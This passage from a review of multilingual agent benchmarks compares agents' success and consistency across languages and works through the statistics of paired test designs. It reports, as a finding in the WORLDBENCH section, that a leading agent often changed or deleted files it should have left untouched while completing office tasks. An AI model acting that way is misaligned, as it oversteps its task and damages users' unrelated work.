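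Kim and colleagues also trained the smallest model in the table on the outcomes of finished tasks, as the ThinkingBox team did. Its pass@1 rose by 10 points, or by 6 when they repeated the test with eight runs per task. On tasks it solved at least once, its success rate rose from 70% to 78%. This is modest evidence that training can improve consistency as well as average success.

K-BrowseComp tests web research in Korean. On the 300 questions that native speakers wrote and checked, leading models such as GPT-5.5 scored between 30.0% and 45.7%. Lee and colleagues call this a substantial drop from scores on BrowseComp, a similar English test, but the two tests have different questions, so the Korean one may be harder for reasons other than language.

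*J-tau* allows a closer comparison because it adapts τ-bench's airline, shop and telecom tasks to Japan, with Japanese names, airports and prices in yen. It first corrects a scoring fault in the English software. When an agent gave an empty reply or a badly formed tool call, the software retried up to three times and then left the run out of the average. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 93.3% on the English airline tasks under this rule, but 28.7% once such runs counted as failures. The correction made little difference for strong models.

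The table compares five models on the tasks that needed no changes beyond the general localisation, with three runs per task in each language.

| Model | Airline, English → Japanese | Shop, English → Japanese | Telecom, English → Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.1% → 85.4% | 82.5% → 85.4% | 85.1% → 90.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 94.3% → 91.1% | 82.9% → 80.4% | 98.2% → 98.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.5% → 83.7% | 90.0% → 82.9% | 98.5% → 96.2% |
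| Kimi K3 | 87.0% → 73.2% | 84.2% → 47.5% | 88.9% → 67.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.9% → 52.8% | 72.1% → 35.4% | 80.1% → 50.0% |

Eleven models were tested on both versions, which gives 33 comparisons. Scores were lower in Japanese in 28 of them, equal in two and higher in three. The difference varied greatly by model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher in Japanese across all 235 tasks (88.1% against 86.0% in English), while Qwen3.5-9B scored about 32 points lower.

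Kimi K3's large drop may have little to do with how well it handles Japanese. The τ-bench prompt tells models to write in JSON, a data format. Kimi K3 applied this instruction to its messages to the customer more often in Japanese, which made the run fail.

The simulated user also caused many of the failures. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a judge, attributed 43 of GLM-5.2's 85 failed runs in Japanese to the simulated user, and 19 of Qwen3.5-397B's 89. Counting every failure against the agent would therefore underrate its reliability, as in English.

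The most useful evidence for Chinese concerns the kinds of failure. *BabelArena* includes VitaBench, a test of food delivery, shop and travel services that its developers originally wrote in Chinese. A language model classified 400 failed VitaBench runs in each of four languages. English and Chinese runs failed in similar ways. Wrong or incomplete final results were the most common problem, followed by faulty reasoning and misuse of tools. Thai and Tamil runs had larger shares of tool errors and unproductive loops.

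### Three successes in English or one in another language

Nguyen and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B on 278 tasks from τ²-bench, with three runs per task. The table compares their all-English baseline with the fully translated version. The last column is the product of the other two, so it is approximate.

| Language | pass@1 | pass^3 ÷ pass@1 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
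| Average of the five other languages | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Mandarin | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Thai | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

Switching from English to another language lowers pass@1 by 0.11. Requiring an agent to succeed in all three runs in English lowers its score by 0.21, almost twice as much. This drop would be smaller with two runs and larger with 20. In the average non-English language, pass^3 is 0.68 below a perfect score, and 0.59 of that shortfall is also present in English.

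The ratio of pass^3 to pass@1 falls only slightly, from 0.66 to 0.62, and it tends to fall whenever an agent becomes less accurate. These averages are therefore not evidence that agents are much less consistent in another language on the tasks they can do, though Thai may be an exception.

*BabelArena* shows the same pattern with newer models and more languages. Its seven high-resource languages, including English, have plentiful training text, while its eight low-resource ones, such as Khmer and Telugu, have little. For the five models tested, pass^3, which requires three successes, was 13 to 19 points lower than pass@1 within the high-resource group. Pass@1 was 6 to 10 points lower in the low-resource group than in the high-resource group. The ratio of pass^3 to pass@1 averaged about 0.64 in both groups.

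*OmnilingualGAIA2*, a test of phone-assistant tasks in English and ten other languages, shows a clear exception. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 14.0 points lower on pass@1 outside English than in English. The gap shrank to 9.1 points when one success in three runs was enough and grew to 17.5 when all three had to succeed. The agent could still do most of the tasks outside English, but less reliably. For most of the other six agents, extra attempts did not make up the loss.

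The researchers attribute 55% of this gap to the agent, 35% to errors in the translated tasks and 10% to the grading. In one task, the Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese translations turned an instruction to find events by their "titles" into a request for job titles, and the agent failed the task on every run in those languages.

In every setting of Nguyen and colleagues' test, the most common mistakes were leaving out a required action, breaking a policy rule, and misreading the request. These mistakes were more frequent in the other languages. Badly formed tool calls remained rare even when the tool descriptions were in another language.

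English scores predicted average success in other languages better than they predicted consistency. Across the nine combinations of model and business, English pass@1 correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with pass@1 in each other language. For the consistency ratio, the correlation ranged from 0.49 for Thai to 0.88 for Mandarin. With only nine data points, the true correlation for Thai could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to almost 0.9, so a company planning to use an agent in Thai would need to test the agent's consistency in Thai.

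### Code, sums and everyday requests

The language of a request matters less when the task contains little ordinary language. In *MAPS*, an agent answered 47.4% of GAIA's research questions correctly in English and an average of 35.8% in 11 other languages. The average loss was only 0.1 points on mathematics problems and 1.3 points on software repairs, where equations and code stayed the same.

These tests used different agents, but that doesn't seem to explain the contrast. When the researchers gave the GAIA agent the mathematics problems, it again lost only 0.1 points. *MAPS* translates only the request and leaves the web pages and software in English, so it doesn't show how an agent would do if everything were in, say, Korean.

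*WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses separate office tasks for each of seven languages, with local names, documents and currencies. An agent might have to update a spreadsheet and email someone about it. The agent passes only if it gets the result right and leaves every unrelated file unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the nine agents in the main comparison, passed 58.4% of the tasks in American English, between 46% and 50% in each of five other European languages, and 38.6% in Chinese. Most other models also did best in English.

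These gaps are probably too large to be chance, but the tasks differ between languages and may not be equally hard. Ranaldi and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as differences between settings, not as pure effects of language. The agents also ran each task only once, so the results don't show how consistently the agents perform.

Two findings from English reappear when the results for all the languages are combined. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate fell from 60.6% on tasks that need two steps to 35.1% on those that need five. It produced the right result in 59.3% of runs but passed only 49.2%, because in the other runs with the right result it had changed or deleted a file it should have left alone.

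### Is a difference of 0.11 more than noise?

Suppose a tester runs an agent once on each of 50 tasks in English and it scores 0.62. The standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 50), or about 0.07. If the agent then scores 0.51 on 50 different tasks in Thai, the standard error of the difference is about 0.10, barely smaller than the measured loss of 0.11. If 0.11 were the true loss, a tester using this many tasks would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five.

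Using the same tasks in both languages helps because a hard task usually lowers both scores, so its difficulty partly cancels out. Repeating the runs reduces the variation that remains. With n tasks and K runs per task in each language,

variance of the difference = (D + 2W / K) / n

where W is the average variance between runs of one task, and D measures how much the effect of language varies from task to task. If the tasks in the two languages are different, 2V replaces D, where V is the variance of the success rate between tasks.

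The table uses assumed values of 0.10 for V and 0.14 for W, which roughly fit Nguyen and colleagues' English scores. The assumed value of D is 0.04, meaning that most tasks that are hard in English are also hard in the other language.

| Design | Standard error of the difference | 0.11 in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 different tasks per language, one run each | 0.098 | 1.1 |
| 50 different tasks per language, three runs each | 0.077 | 1.4 |
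| The same 50 tasks, one run each | 0.080 | 1.4 |
| The same 50 tasks, three runs each | 0.052 | 2.1 |
| The same 50 tasks, eight runs each | 0.039 | 2.8 |
| The same 278 tasks, three runs each | 0.022 | 5.0 |

A difference usually counts as significant at about two standard errors. With 50 tasks, neither pairing nor three runs is enough alone, but together they just reach that level. The last row matches the size of Nguyen and colleagues' test for one model in one language. Their overall loss of 0.11 is very unlikely to be chance because it is an average over three models and five languages, but their results for one model on the 50 airline tasks in one language are much less certain.

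Paired results also need a paired test. *OmnilingualGAIA2* uses McNemar's test, which looks only at tasks that an agent solved in one language and not the other. Suppose an agent solves six more of 50 tasks in English than in Thai. The difference is significant if the agent solved six tasks only in English and none only in Thai (p = 0.03), but not if it solved ten only in English and four only in Thai (p = 0.18).

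The Japanese results show how misleading a small set of tasks can be. On the 41 airline tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.8 points lower in Japanese than in English. That is a difference of 12 runs out of 123, which could come from four tasks that the model always solved in English and never in Japanese. A tester who used only the airline tasks would conclude that the model is much worse in Japanese, although it did better in Japanese on the shop and telecom tasks.

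More tasks and runs can't correct for a test that is harder in one language. In Nguyen and colleagues' error analysis, the simulated user made a serious mistake in 21% of cases in English, but in 23% to 31% when everything was in another language. Part of the 0.11 difference may therefore come from the simulated user rather than the agent.
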